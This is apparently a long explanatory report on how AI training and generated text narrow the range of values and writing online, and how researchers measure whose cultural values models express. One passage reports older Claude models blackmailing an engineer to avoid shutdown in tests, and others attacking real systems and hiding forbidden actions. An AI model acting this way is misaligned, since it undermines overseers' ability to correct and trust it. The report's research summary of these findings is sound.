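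Researchers disagree about how AI-generated text affects the variety of writing. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-written or AI-assisted by mid-2025. As AI text increased, the web became less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, with no significant loss of accuracy or stylistic variety. *emb-diversity* (2026) found nearly the opposite when it compared about 800 essays by people with 800 by models on the same questions. The two sets were equally varied in meaning, but the models' style was far more uniform. In *SlopBench* (2026), the output of every model tested was more varied than a human reference text.

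These results come from different kinds of text and different measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. For values, the cheerful tone may matter most, because people often reveal how a rule burdens them when they complain about it, and a more positive web probably contains fewer complaints.

### Rewriting what people wrote

Some developers now have a model reword web pages before another model trains on them. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) reworded pages from the C4 web corpus in several styles, including Wikipedia's, and found that training on the original and reworded pages together was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. In Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus, models wrote 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

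Rewording can save a page that a quality filter would reject, since those filters tend to favour encyclopedia style, but it can also remove the writer's reasons, which made the page worth saving. Suppose the sister on the cannery bus writes, "I told my uncle no. He never came when Mum was sick, and my boy needs shoes." A model might reword this as "Wage earners in the community sometimes limit their financial support to relatives." The new sentence is accurate and would probably pass the filter. But the original shows that she expects help to go both ways and puts her child before her uncle. A model trained only on the new version would learn that some people refuse, but not what they think justifies it.

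Writing assistants can change a text earlier, while its author is still deciding what to say. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 118 people, about half of them in India and half in the United States. They wrote short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, with or without suggestions from a model as they typed. The model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. Indians accepted 25% of its suggestions and Americans 19%, but Indians more often had to change what they had accepted, so the tool saved them less time. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly by moving the Indians' writing towards American styles.

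The experiment is good evidence that suggestions can shift what people write in one sitting, but it can't show whether the shift lasts or changes what anyone values. A person who accepts the suggestion "Christmas" in an essay may still celebrate Diwali at home, but anyone who later reads the essay, including a developer collecting training text, will learn about Christmas.

A much larger study of rewriting by Sourati and colleagues (2026) covered more than 880,000 texts. Chang reports that the models kept the core content but made the texts more alike in complexity and weakened the clues to who wrote them. An editor who checks only whether the facts are still there would miss these losses.

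### When a model also does the choosing

AI systems increasingly choose between texts as well as writing them. They rank search results, grade pages for training corpora and pick the best of several drafts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had found a similar bias in older models, which scored their own news summaries above others that people judged equally good.

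Neither study used folktales or family disputes, so the bias may not carry over to them. If it does, an archive that asked a model to choose between a villager's clumsy account of a funeral and the model's own tidy summary would tend to keep the summary. Hiding the authors' names might not help, because the model could favour its own writing style. Archivists have always had tastes, as Jenkinson complained, but their tastes vary. When thousands of archives and search tools rely on the same few models, they are likely to discard the same kinds of text. A model can still usefully sort a backlog or find duplicates, provided that somebody who knows the community makes the final choice between human and machine versions.

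### Opening what nobody could read

AI can also bring people closer to the original words. The Yiddish Book Center, an American library, has scanned more than 12,000 books, most of them from the last hundred years. Nobody could search the scans for a word until a recognition program, Jochre 3, turned them into text. The books contain about 723 million words, and Katz and colleagues used them for nearly four-fifths of a new Yiddish corpus, compared with 0.3% from Wikipedia.

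The team then trained an existing open model further on this corpus, which took about nine days on a single processor. The new model did better on Yiddish tasks than open models of similar size, and its Yiddish was more natural and less like German. A small team can therefore do a lot with good text once other people have spent years collecting and scanning it.

The corpus also shows how privacy can conflict with keeping a record of disagreement. Nearly a fifth of its words came from two online forums, a rare source of everyday Yiddish. To protect their users, the team removed names, dates and the links between posts and replies, then shuffled the text. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means a model can't learn from the corpus who was answering whom.

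An AI system's version of a tape is most clearly useful when it leads people back to the recording. A rough transcript could help the widow's granddaughter find and listen to the minutes in which the widow talks about her brothers-in-law. A wrong word in the transcript would do little harm, because the granddaughter could hear the right one on the tape. The same transcript would be much riskier if the archive published it without the recording, or gave a chatbot only the transcript to summarise.

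Chang considers when tools like these might lead people to use a minority language more, using Hakka in Taiwan as an example. Earlier research linked the decline of Hakka to television, migration out of Hakka districts and marriage with speakers of other languages. Chang suggests AI could add to the decline if it handles the same tasks better in Mandarin than in Hakka, since people may switch for convenience while still feeling Hakka. A system would have to meet several conditions to widen the use of Hakka instead.

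- Its sources cover different dialects, generations and everyday speech, and state the place and date of each.
- It keeps the dialect a user asks for instead of replacing it with a standard form.
- People can finish real tasks in Hakka without having to switch language.
- Speakers decide what developers may collect, and their corrections change what the system does.

Chang has no data on what AI is doing to Hakka, and offers these ideas for others to test. Some of the conditions can conflict. A developer could make many more tasks possible by supporting only the dialect with the most text, but the system would then treat words from other dialects as mistakes. Chang accepts standard forms when users want them, for instance in teaching, but objects to a system that imposes them unasked. No system can replace parents who speak Hakka to their children, and Chang wants to judge such systems by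 what people do in the language, since a company can quickly increase the amount of Hakka text without anybody speaking more of it.

### Checks an editor can run

Editors of encyclopedias, community websites and archive catalogues can test an AI summary, rewrite or translation before publishing it. Several tests for this adapt Chang's proposals for research on Hakka.

1. *Count what the new version kept.* List the dates, speakers, exceptions, reasons and objections in the original, and work out the share that survives. The four records about wages contain at least nine such details: four dates, the elder's strict rule, the widow's refusal, the sister's exception, the 2026 agreement and the elders' objection. The one-sentence answer kept only a vague form of the rule, or one in nine. Don't count a text with no such details as a perfect score.
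2. *Judge meaning and manner separately.* Ask one reader whether the facts are right and another whether a person from that place would put it that way. Record where the readers disagree.
3. *Find two fluent readers for every translation*, if possible of different ages or dialects. If nobody can check a page, leave it unpublished.
4. *Ask the search tool the same question ten times*, then ask for a different view. Compare the answers with the disagreements in the record. Repeat the test in the local language.
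5. *Let people choose between human and machine versions*, without telling them which is which.
6. *Keep the original and link to it.* Label the AI version in words for readers and in the page's code for crawlers, so that developers can leave it out of training data. Don't rely on a detector to find it later.
7. *Send in a correction, and ask again a month later.* If the old answer comes back, the speakers who supplied the correction have no real control over the system.

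## Setting the values a model shows by default

Most young workers who ask an AI model about their first month's pay won't say where they live or what their relatives expect. The model will answer without these details, even if it has no village records to search. After pretraining alone, a model could continue the question in the style of a bank's advice page, a sermon on generosity or a cousin's complaint. Post-training makes a few of these continuations far more likely than the rest, and the values they reflect become the model's defaults.

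### From ratings to a reward

Developers usually begin by training the new model to imitate good answers to thousands of questions, written by people or other models. Raters then choose the better of two answers to the same question. Many raters are contractors who follow a company's instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 of them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that these raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

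Forty people can't judge every answer, so the developer trains a *reward model* to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and a standard formula links the scores to the choices:

share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the two scores differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Nobody can tell from the scores whether the other 40 were careless or the only raters who grew up with a duty to share.

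Written principles can replace some human ratings. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written principle. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices train the reward model. Whoever writes the principles therefore influences millions of comparisons that no person reads.

### How 60 to 40 becomes 98 to 2

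The developer then trains the model to give answers with high scores. If the training pursued the score alone, the model would drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. The best balance between reward and penalty has an exact form:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*)

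- *x* is the question and *y* is one possible answer.
- *p*₀ is the probability the model gave that answer before this stage, and *p* is its probability afterwards.
- *r* is the reward model's score.
- *β* sets the strength of the penalty. A small *β* means a weak penalty, so the score matters more.
- The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing every result by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

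Suppose answer A is that the young worker should build up savings before helping relatives, and answer B is that the worker should set aside the relatives' share first. Raters prefer A by 60 to 40, and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. The formula multiplies the odds for A by 1.5 to the power of 1/*β*.

| *β* | Odds for A | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
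| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers have good reason to choose a small *β*, because they want reliable answers. If 60% of raters notice a mistake in a sum, everyone benefits when the model almost always avoids it. But the same setting applies to questions about cousins and wages, where the 40% who disagree with the majority haven't made a mistake.

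Real training usually stops before it reaches the formula's exact solution, so the shift may be smaller. A model can also give thousands of answers rather than two, and every rater might prefer one that explained both customs to either A or B. The choices record how many people prefer an answer but not how much they care, so 60 raters with a slight preference for saving outvote 40 who find answer A shameful. The starting odds are rarely even. If the model had favoured A by 3 to 1 beforehand, it would give A 82% of the time even with *β* = 1. A user who mentions the village changes *x* and may get a quite different answer.

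### How alike the answers are

The best-known evidence that models give a narrow range of answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They put 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to several models, 50 times per model. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

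Much of the similarity in these scores comes simply from answering the same request, though a real effect remains. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison with answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in the original study, even under a setting meant to add variety.

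Nobody has yet measured how varied people's own answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models. When they labelled 2,150 metaphors for time from models in the original study, 90.2% used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so part of this lack of variety may be faithful imitation.

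*Artificial Hivemind* also reports a less famous result that matters more for values. Twenty-five people rated each of several hundred answers, and reward models tracked the average rating less well when people disagreed or liked the answers about equally. Suppose raters like answers A and B equally, but the reward model mistakenly scores A 0.4 higher. With *β* = 0.1, the formula implies that the language model gives A 98% of the time, although no majority preferred it.

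### Where the sameness begins

Some developers release versions of a model from before and after post-training, which lets researchers see what changed. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared the two versions in eight families of open models. They asked the models for the best way to tackle climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the proposals into 48 topics. After post-training, the models mentioned renewable energy much more often, and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often.

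Peter and colleagues describe renewables as nearly 50 times more likely to appear in answers from large post-trained models than in those from smaller models without post-training, but the figure is a ratio of odds. If the smaller models mentioned renewables in 30% of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 95%, or about three times as often. The comparison also combines the effects of post-training and model size. The team found a similar narrowing in answers about poverty and homelessness. Retraining and universal basic income became more common, while reform of pensions and of landlords' practices became rarer. Universal basic income is a fairly bold proposal, so the answers didn't simply shift toward the safest ideas.

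Post-training may bring out a preference the model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers were already very similar after models were trained to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Later stages made them only slightly more similar. The researchers also tested models that had only been pretrained. Asked to complete a metaphor about time, one of these models gave varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the request, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

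They also tried to teach a model new metaphors. Adding "Time is a sandwich", with an explanation, once to a set of about a thousand training examples had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of cases. The model learned a metaphor it already favoured after one example, but needed five to seven repeats to learn the sandwich one.

In the formula's terms, Fortier and colleagues showed that *p*₀ can be very lopsided as soon as a model starts acting as an assistant. The reward then strengthens a preference from pretraining. This fits the results on climate change, because Peter and colleagues compared assistants with models not yet trained to act as assistants. A developer who stopped using raters would therefore not get all the variety back.

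The experiments are weak evidence about values because they covered metaphors on five topics, and the teaching experiments used a single small model. If values behave the same way, one example of a worker who puts relatives first would disappear, as the sandwich did, unless pretraining had already made that answer plausible. A quality filter that removed such accounts from the pretraining corpus would then make post-training harder too.

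Users can recover some variety by changing their prompts. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to imagine being a poet, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and many more answers became too obscure to classify.

### Three designs for pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three designs for models meant to serve people with different values. The table applies each design to the young worker's question.

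| Design | What the young worker would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show a range of reasonable views | The case for saving first, for giving first, and for giving only for school fees and funerals | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Follow a requested view | Advice from an elder's position, if the worker asks for it | Few people ask, and the model may supply a stereotype |
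| Match a population's spread | Advice to save in 60 conversations out of 100, and to give in the other 40 | The advice depends on luck |

Giving answers in proportion to how common they are in a population suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but few people would want advice chosen at random that way. Following a requested view works well for users who know which view they want, such as a believer who asks what their own church teaches. Presenting a range of views is the most useful default for someone who hasn't thought about the question before, though it makes answers longer and can leave a worried person without advice.

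A model could show a range of values by putting several characters on the screen at once, such as an elder and a young wage earner. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* because a single confident voice makes an answer look settled. They acknowledge that researchers have mostly judged pluralistic systems by automatic scores or experts' opinions, so little is known about how ordinary users respond. Characters can also drift out of role within about eight turns of conversation.

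### Asking more people

All three designs need information about what different people prefer. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links ratings to the people who gave them. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to 21 models, often about values and controversial subjects, and scored the answers. A developer using PRISM can find out who the 40 dissenters were and train a model to follow their view on request. The participants worked online and mostly in English, so people like the Ju/'hoan villager with store debts are still missing.

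Adding more raters doesn't help if the answers they compare are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models. A rater who believes in giving can't express that if both answers advise saving. The team therefore prompted models to write different answers and collected nearly 200,000 comparisons of them. The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, is probably the most practical of these projects, because any developer can vary the answers raters see.

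In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and was about equally capable. But a proposal was included only if it won support across the participants' main opinion groups. Proposals to rank the common good above individual rights, or the other way round, divided the groups and were left out. The two sisters on the cannery bus disagree about much the same thing, so a model trained only on points of consensus would have little guidance on their disagreement.

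### Closer to the average, with fewer opinions

A developer could instead train a model to answer as people in a particular country do. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tried this on six small open models, using the World Values Survey. They told each model to answer as a specific person, such as a female teacher in China, and compared its answers with those of real respondents in 14 countries. They then trained the models on survey answers from 20 other respondents per country and asked again.

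Every model came closer to the real answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models also began to give similar answers for people from very different places. A diversity score measured the average difference between the answers given for people in different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the training and below 11 after it, with one scoring 0.5. For example, 53.8% of the real respondents said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", but after training, nearly all the models chose "do not trust very much" every time.

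Part of the explanation may be how researchers score a model's closeness to a population. Suppose 70% of a population answers yes to a question. A model that always answers yes will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that answers yes 70% of the time reproduces the population's split exactly, but matches a randomly chosen person only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A developer who looked only at closeness would choose the first model, which never gives the minority's answer.

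For some people, even closeness got worse. Training made answers for one Nigerian character less accurate in every model family, and the score in one Qwen model fell from 51.5 to 37.6. The study tested only small models trained to imitate survey answers and questioned in English, so training with rewards might turn out better or worse. The results are still a good reason to ask for a diversity score whenever a company announces that its model now matches a country's values.

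### What developers promise, and whom they asked

The largest developers mention pluralism in their published principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to help people on their own terms, to act in ways that people from many traditions could accept and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to take an objective point of view by default and to present the main positions fairly where people disagree. Both companies also let users ask for a particular outlook, though they limit dangerous help. In effect, neither tries to make its models' views match those of a population.

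These rules work best on questions that everyone recognises as controversial, such as abortion. A question about what to do with a first month's pay looks like a request for practical help, so a model may recommend an emergency fund without treating this as taking a side, and without breaking any rule about contested subjects.

Ghosh and colleagues call such documents "centrally authored", and the companies do make the final decisions. Anthropic asked outside experts for comments on its constitution. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed parts of it. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports a study, published in March 2026, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI. Anthropic uses its research on users to adjust Claude's behaviour, but users don't vote on the company's principles.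 The study also left out people who don't use Claude, probably including most elders in places like the fishing community.

### How far the training carries over

A written principle matters only if it changes what a model does in situations its training didn't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that this can happen. The researchers worked with older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI behaved well cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the stories also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

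A very different kind of training did as well or better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, and had Claude revise each reply against the relevant part of the constitution. Training on this set worked as well as training on a set of test-like stories 28 times its size. A model trained on the unrevised replies misbehaved 19% of the time. The model apparently learned something from the reasons that it could apply elsewhere. This suggests that a model being taught values should learn *why* the sister pays school fees but refuses her uncle, since the rule alone may not carry over to a case about rent.

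Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is much less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. The interpretability team now spends more of its time investigating failures, including cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take.

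Lindsey and Kutasov and colleagues disagree less than it seems, because Kutasov and colleagues also found training that didn't carry over. Stories that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of broader audits, and a model could give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself. Their controlled comparisons on older models show that some methods carry over much better than others. Lindsey's judgement is broader and seven months more recent, and is probably the better guide to what happens when nobody takes special care, but it comes from an account of a team's plans rather than an experiment.

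Results on a related method also conflict. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of written principles before the usual post-training. Two models with identical post-training could then adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents covered. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The effects tended to vanish after the model was trained to reason through problems, and they didn't extend to more realistic tests. The two groups used different documents and models, so either result may depend on those choices.

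Most of this research concerns blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, which nearly every culture condemns. A separate question is whether a model that learns to respect several views of family duty in conversation also respects them when it acts. A developer could test this fairly cheaply. The developer would train a model, in English conversations, to explain different customs about sharing wages with relatives, and then ask it to set up a new earner's bank account with automatic payments for rent, savings and anything else that matters. If the model fills the savings account first and never asks about relatives, the habit has not carried over.

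## Testing whose values a model expresses

To test whose values a model expresses, researchers usually give it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered, then check whose answers are closest to the model's. Most use the World Values Survey, which also supplied the data on how societies change. The developer's published principles and a few striking answers from the model are not enough to show whose values it expresses.

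### Putting a model on the map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's questions to place countries on a map with two axes.

| Axis | Questions that decide a country's position |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular | Importance of God; national pride; respect for authority; whether abortion can be justified; whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination |
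| Survival to self-expression | Happiness; trust in other people; signing petitions; whether homosexuality can be justified; whether security or having a say matters more as a national goal |

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the self-expression axis as showing how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. That is close to the young worker's problem, but none of the five questions mentions relatives. The axis reflects family duty only because countries that give one kind of answer tend to give the others too. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two axes account for about 71% of the differences between societies. They fit individuals much less well.

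Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, set out a procedure that many others have followed.

1. Ask the model each question, telling it to answer as "an average human being". Repeat this with ten slightly different wordings.
2. Ask again, telling it to answer as someone born and living in a named country.
3. Express each answer as a number of standard deviations from the average respondent's, and combine the ten results using weights calculated from people's answers. This gives two coordinates, *x* for self-expression and *y* for secular values.
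4. Measure the distance from the model (*m*) to each country (*c*):

*d* = √((*x*ₘ − *x*꜀)² + (*y*ₘ − *y*꜀)²)

Suppose a model's default answers put it at (3.0, 0.5) and surveys put a country at (−0.6, −1.0). The gaps are 3.6 and 1.5, so the distance *d* is √(3.6² + 1.5²), or 3.9. If the model moves to (0.6, −0.5) when it answers as someone from that country, *d* falls to 1.3.

### From Finland to Jordan

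*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) tested one of Anthropic's models on 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The model's default answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Its answers were also far more concentrated on a single option than people's were. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave a probability of about 1% to the economy, which 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians had chosen.

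Tao and colleagues compared the values expressed by five OpenAI models, the latest being GPT-4o from 2024, with those of 107 countries and territories. By default, all five models expressed values similar to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's cultural distance was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

Naming a country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, but the effect varied widely: the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, while the distance to Finland rose to 2.43. Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country can also lead a model to replace its usual answer with a stereotype. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, their model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "morally acceptable" less than 1%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians had called it unacceptable and 42% acceptable.

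More recent models still lean the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the mapping with twelve models. Ten gave enough answers to go on the map, and all of them landed on the self-expression side, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four models from Chinese developers. Daryani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other recent models can place a named country fairly close to its surveyed position, though their placements are several years behind.

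A model's values may be far from those of even the closest country. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten kinds of value. Most models were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the people filled in a survey while the models responded to 625 specially written scenarios. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model closest to Finland thinks like a Finn.

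### Changing the question instead of the model

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind this kind of research on five leading models of the time.

*Stability* means that a model's answers stay the same when only the presentation of the question changes. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries. The models' ratings of job applicants' cover letters also changed, sometimes sharply, when the researchers asked for reasons first.

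*Extrapolation* means inferring a model's values on one subject from its values on another. The researchers grouped countries by one or two of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism, and checked whether the groups matched those based on all six. They matched little better than chance, both in models' answers and in real survey data, so the problem is partly that a culture's values on one subject don't reliably predict its values on another. A model that agrees with Japanese people about authority may disagree with them about family.

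*Steering* means getting a model to answer as a particular people would. When the models were told to do this for 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's real answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Prompts tuned on real survey answers cut this to 1.9 times. The comparison probably favors the people, because it seems to compare each country's average answers, which are rarely extreme, with a model's single choices. Even so, Brazil's average answers would have predicted Japanese answers better than a model playing a Japanese person usually did.

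Khan and colleagues also retested a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model ranked countries when they offered four options with no neutral one, but when they added "no preference", it chose that every time. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial, since post-training may have taught it to take the safe option when there is one. Because a researcher could have published either result alone, Khan and colleagues want researchers to register their questions and analysis before they run a test.

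### When noise exceeds the difference between models

Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on the problem. For each model and question they calculated

noise ratio = (*σ*repeat + *σ*wording) / *σ*models

- *σ*repeat is the spread of a model's answers when the researchers ask exactly the same thing ten times.
- *σ*wording is the spread across 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone.
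- *σ*models is the spread between the different models' average answers.

Suppose these are 0.4, 1.3 and 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. The ratio is then (0.4 + 1.3) / 1.5, or about 1.1, so asking once can't reliably distinguish this model from the average one. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs, and the highest was 5.56. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B, a small model, by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

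The count of 49 is on the high side, partly because Nguyen and Ahmad took the cautious approach of adding the two kinds of noise. If the two are independent, the usual way to combine them is √(0.4² + 1.3²), or about 1.36, which lowers the example's ratio to 0.9. Nine of the twelve models were also small, and as a group these were noisier than the commercial models. But GPT-4o, a commercial model, exceeded the limit on six questions out of ten. Averaging over many runs would reduce the random part of the noise, but it wouldn't show which tone gives the "real" answer.

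### What remains of the Western lean

The noise ratio compares the variation within a model with the differences between models, not with the differences between countries. If every model leaned the same way by the same amount, *σ*models would be tiny and the ratio huge, even if all of them were far from Jordan. So the noise mostly undermines precise claims, such as that one company's model is more Swedish than another's, and the shared lean is still evident. The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place average (2.97, 0.59), which is only √(0.38² + 0.09²) = 0.39 from the reference point they took from Tao and colleagues, (3.35, 0.50).

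The lean is also narrower than "Western" suggests. All ten models lean toward self-expression, but their scores on the other axis range from −1.7 to nearly 4. They share a preference for tolerance, autonomy and taking part in politics, but not a particular attitude to God or the nation.

Researchers don't yet know why. Tao and colleagues suggested that the cause may be the English prompts, the training text or the developers' own values. The training text alone doesn't easily explain the result, since the Chinese models lean the same way. Results from AceGPT, an Arabic-focused model, might have identified the cause, but it refused to answer the question about national pride, so it couldn't be placed on the map.

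Asking a model questions in another language changes its answers but doesn't reliably bring them closer to the views of that language's speakers. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model questions in Russian, its answers stayed closer to Americans' than to Russians'. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated the same case of depression as more severe, and recommended a therapist more often, when prompted in English than in Chinese.

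Questionnaires may not measure a model's values at all. People who agree that they enjoy company usually disagree that they prefer to be alone. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires in which models tended to agree with both of two such opposing statements, or to reject both. If all the statements in a questionnaire point the same way, a habit of agreeing can look like a consistent set of values.

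Didenko and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. They gave twenty models 224 short scenarios in which both choices were reasonable. Scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale when the topic, the language or the model's role changed, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. The order of the options could explain some of this stability. The option that raised the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it, and they never swapped the options in the main test, so a model that tends to pick the second option would keep ranking high.

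### Whose country?

A national average can't distinguish the widow from her brothers-in-law. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 individual people in 30 countries, nearly all of them European. They used the European Social Survey, partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey and its results in training. For each question, they scored how close a model's answer was to a person's:

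score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

Average scores across all the questions were higher for people with more education, more money and higher-status jobs. People who felt financially comfortable scored 0.039 above those who were struggling. Protestants scored 0.051 above Muslims and Orthodox Christians, and Swedes 0.090 above Bulgarians. On a five-option question, 0.051 is about a quarter of a step, so the differences are modest, though consistent. *Implicit bias in digital health*, a study of health attitudes, likewise found that models represented internet users and richer, better-educated people more faithfully.

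Privilege doesn't explain all the results. People on farms and in the countryside scored higher than those in big cities, and people who spend almost no time online scored above average. Wightman and colleagues think religion and gender matter partly because several questions concern gay couples and women's equality, topics on which most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights.

Country still helped explain people's scores after the team adjusted for income, education and the other personal characteristics it had recorded. By itself, country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. For most models, it explained much less when the team used only 21 questions about abstract personal values. People in Sofia and Stockholm may hold similar ideals but want different policies, so what researchers conclude about "national values" depends heavily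 on whether their questions cover ideals or policies.

A model can also score high by avoiding commitment. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle option scores 0.76, while one that always picks an extreme scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest overall scores, and both tended to answer in the middle. A model that treats every view as half right would give little help to a young worker who asks for advice about wages.

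### Problems people really bring

Survey questions are short and general, but people ask for advice about particular relatives and bosses. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums in an existing dataset. GPT-4o named the main value behind each of the two options, and the researchers sorted these values into four groups. Human checkers accepted 92% of 800 sampled labels. Then GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose an option in every dilemma.

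All three models chose options based on care and personal ties least often. They preferred exploration and personal growth to care in every forum, though DeepSeek's preference was uncertain in the men's forum. If they also prefer wages to care, a model would favour moving to the city over staying to support an aunt, even though no survey would have included a question about her.

Chen and colleagues gave each option only one label, although a person might stay both out of love and because of the rent. They also didn't compare the models' choices with the advice people would give, so the models may favor growth no more than the forums' users do. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) used a different forced-choice test, in which benevolence, a value similar to care, came third out of ten for seven of eight models. The two tests used different models and lists of values, but their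 results still make it hard to say that "models rank care last" without naming the test.

### Describing a value and applying it

A model can express some values when prompted that it doesn't express by default. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 survey questions in several ways. They told the model that the user came from a certain country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict what such a person would say. They then measured the gap between the model's answers and people's actual answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

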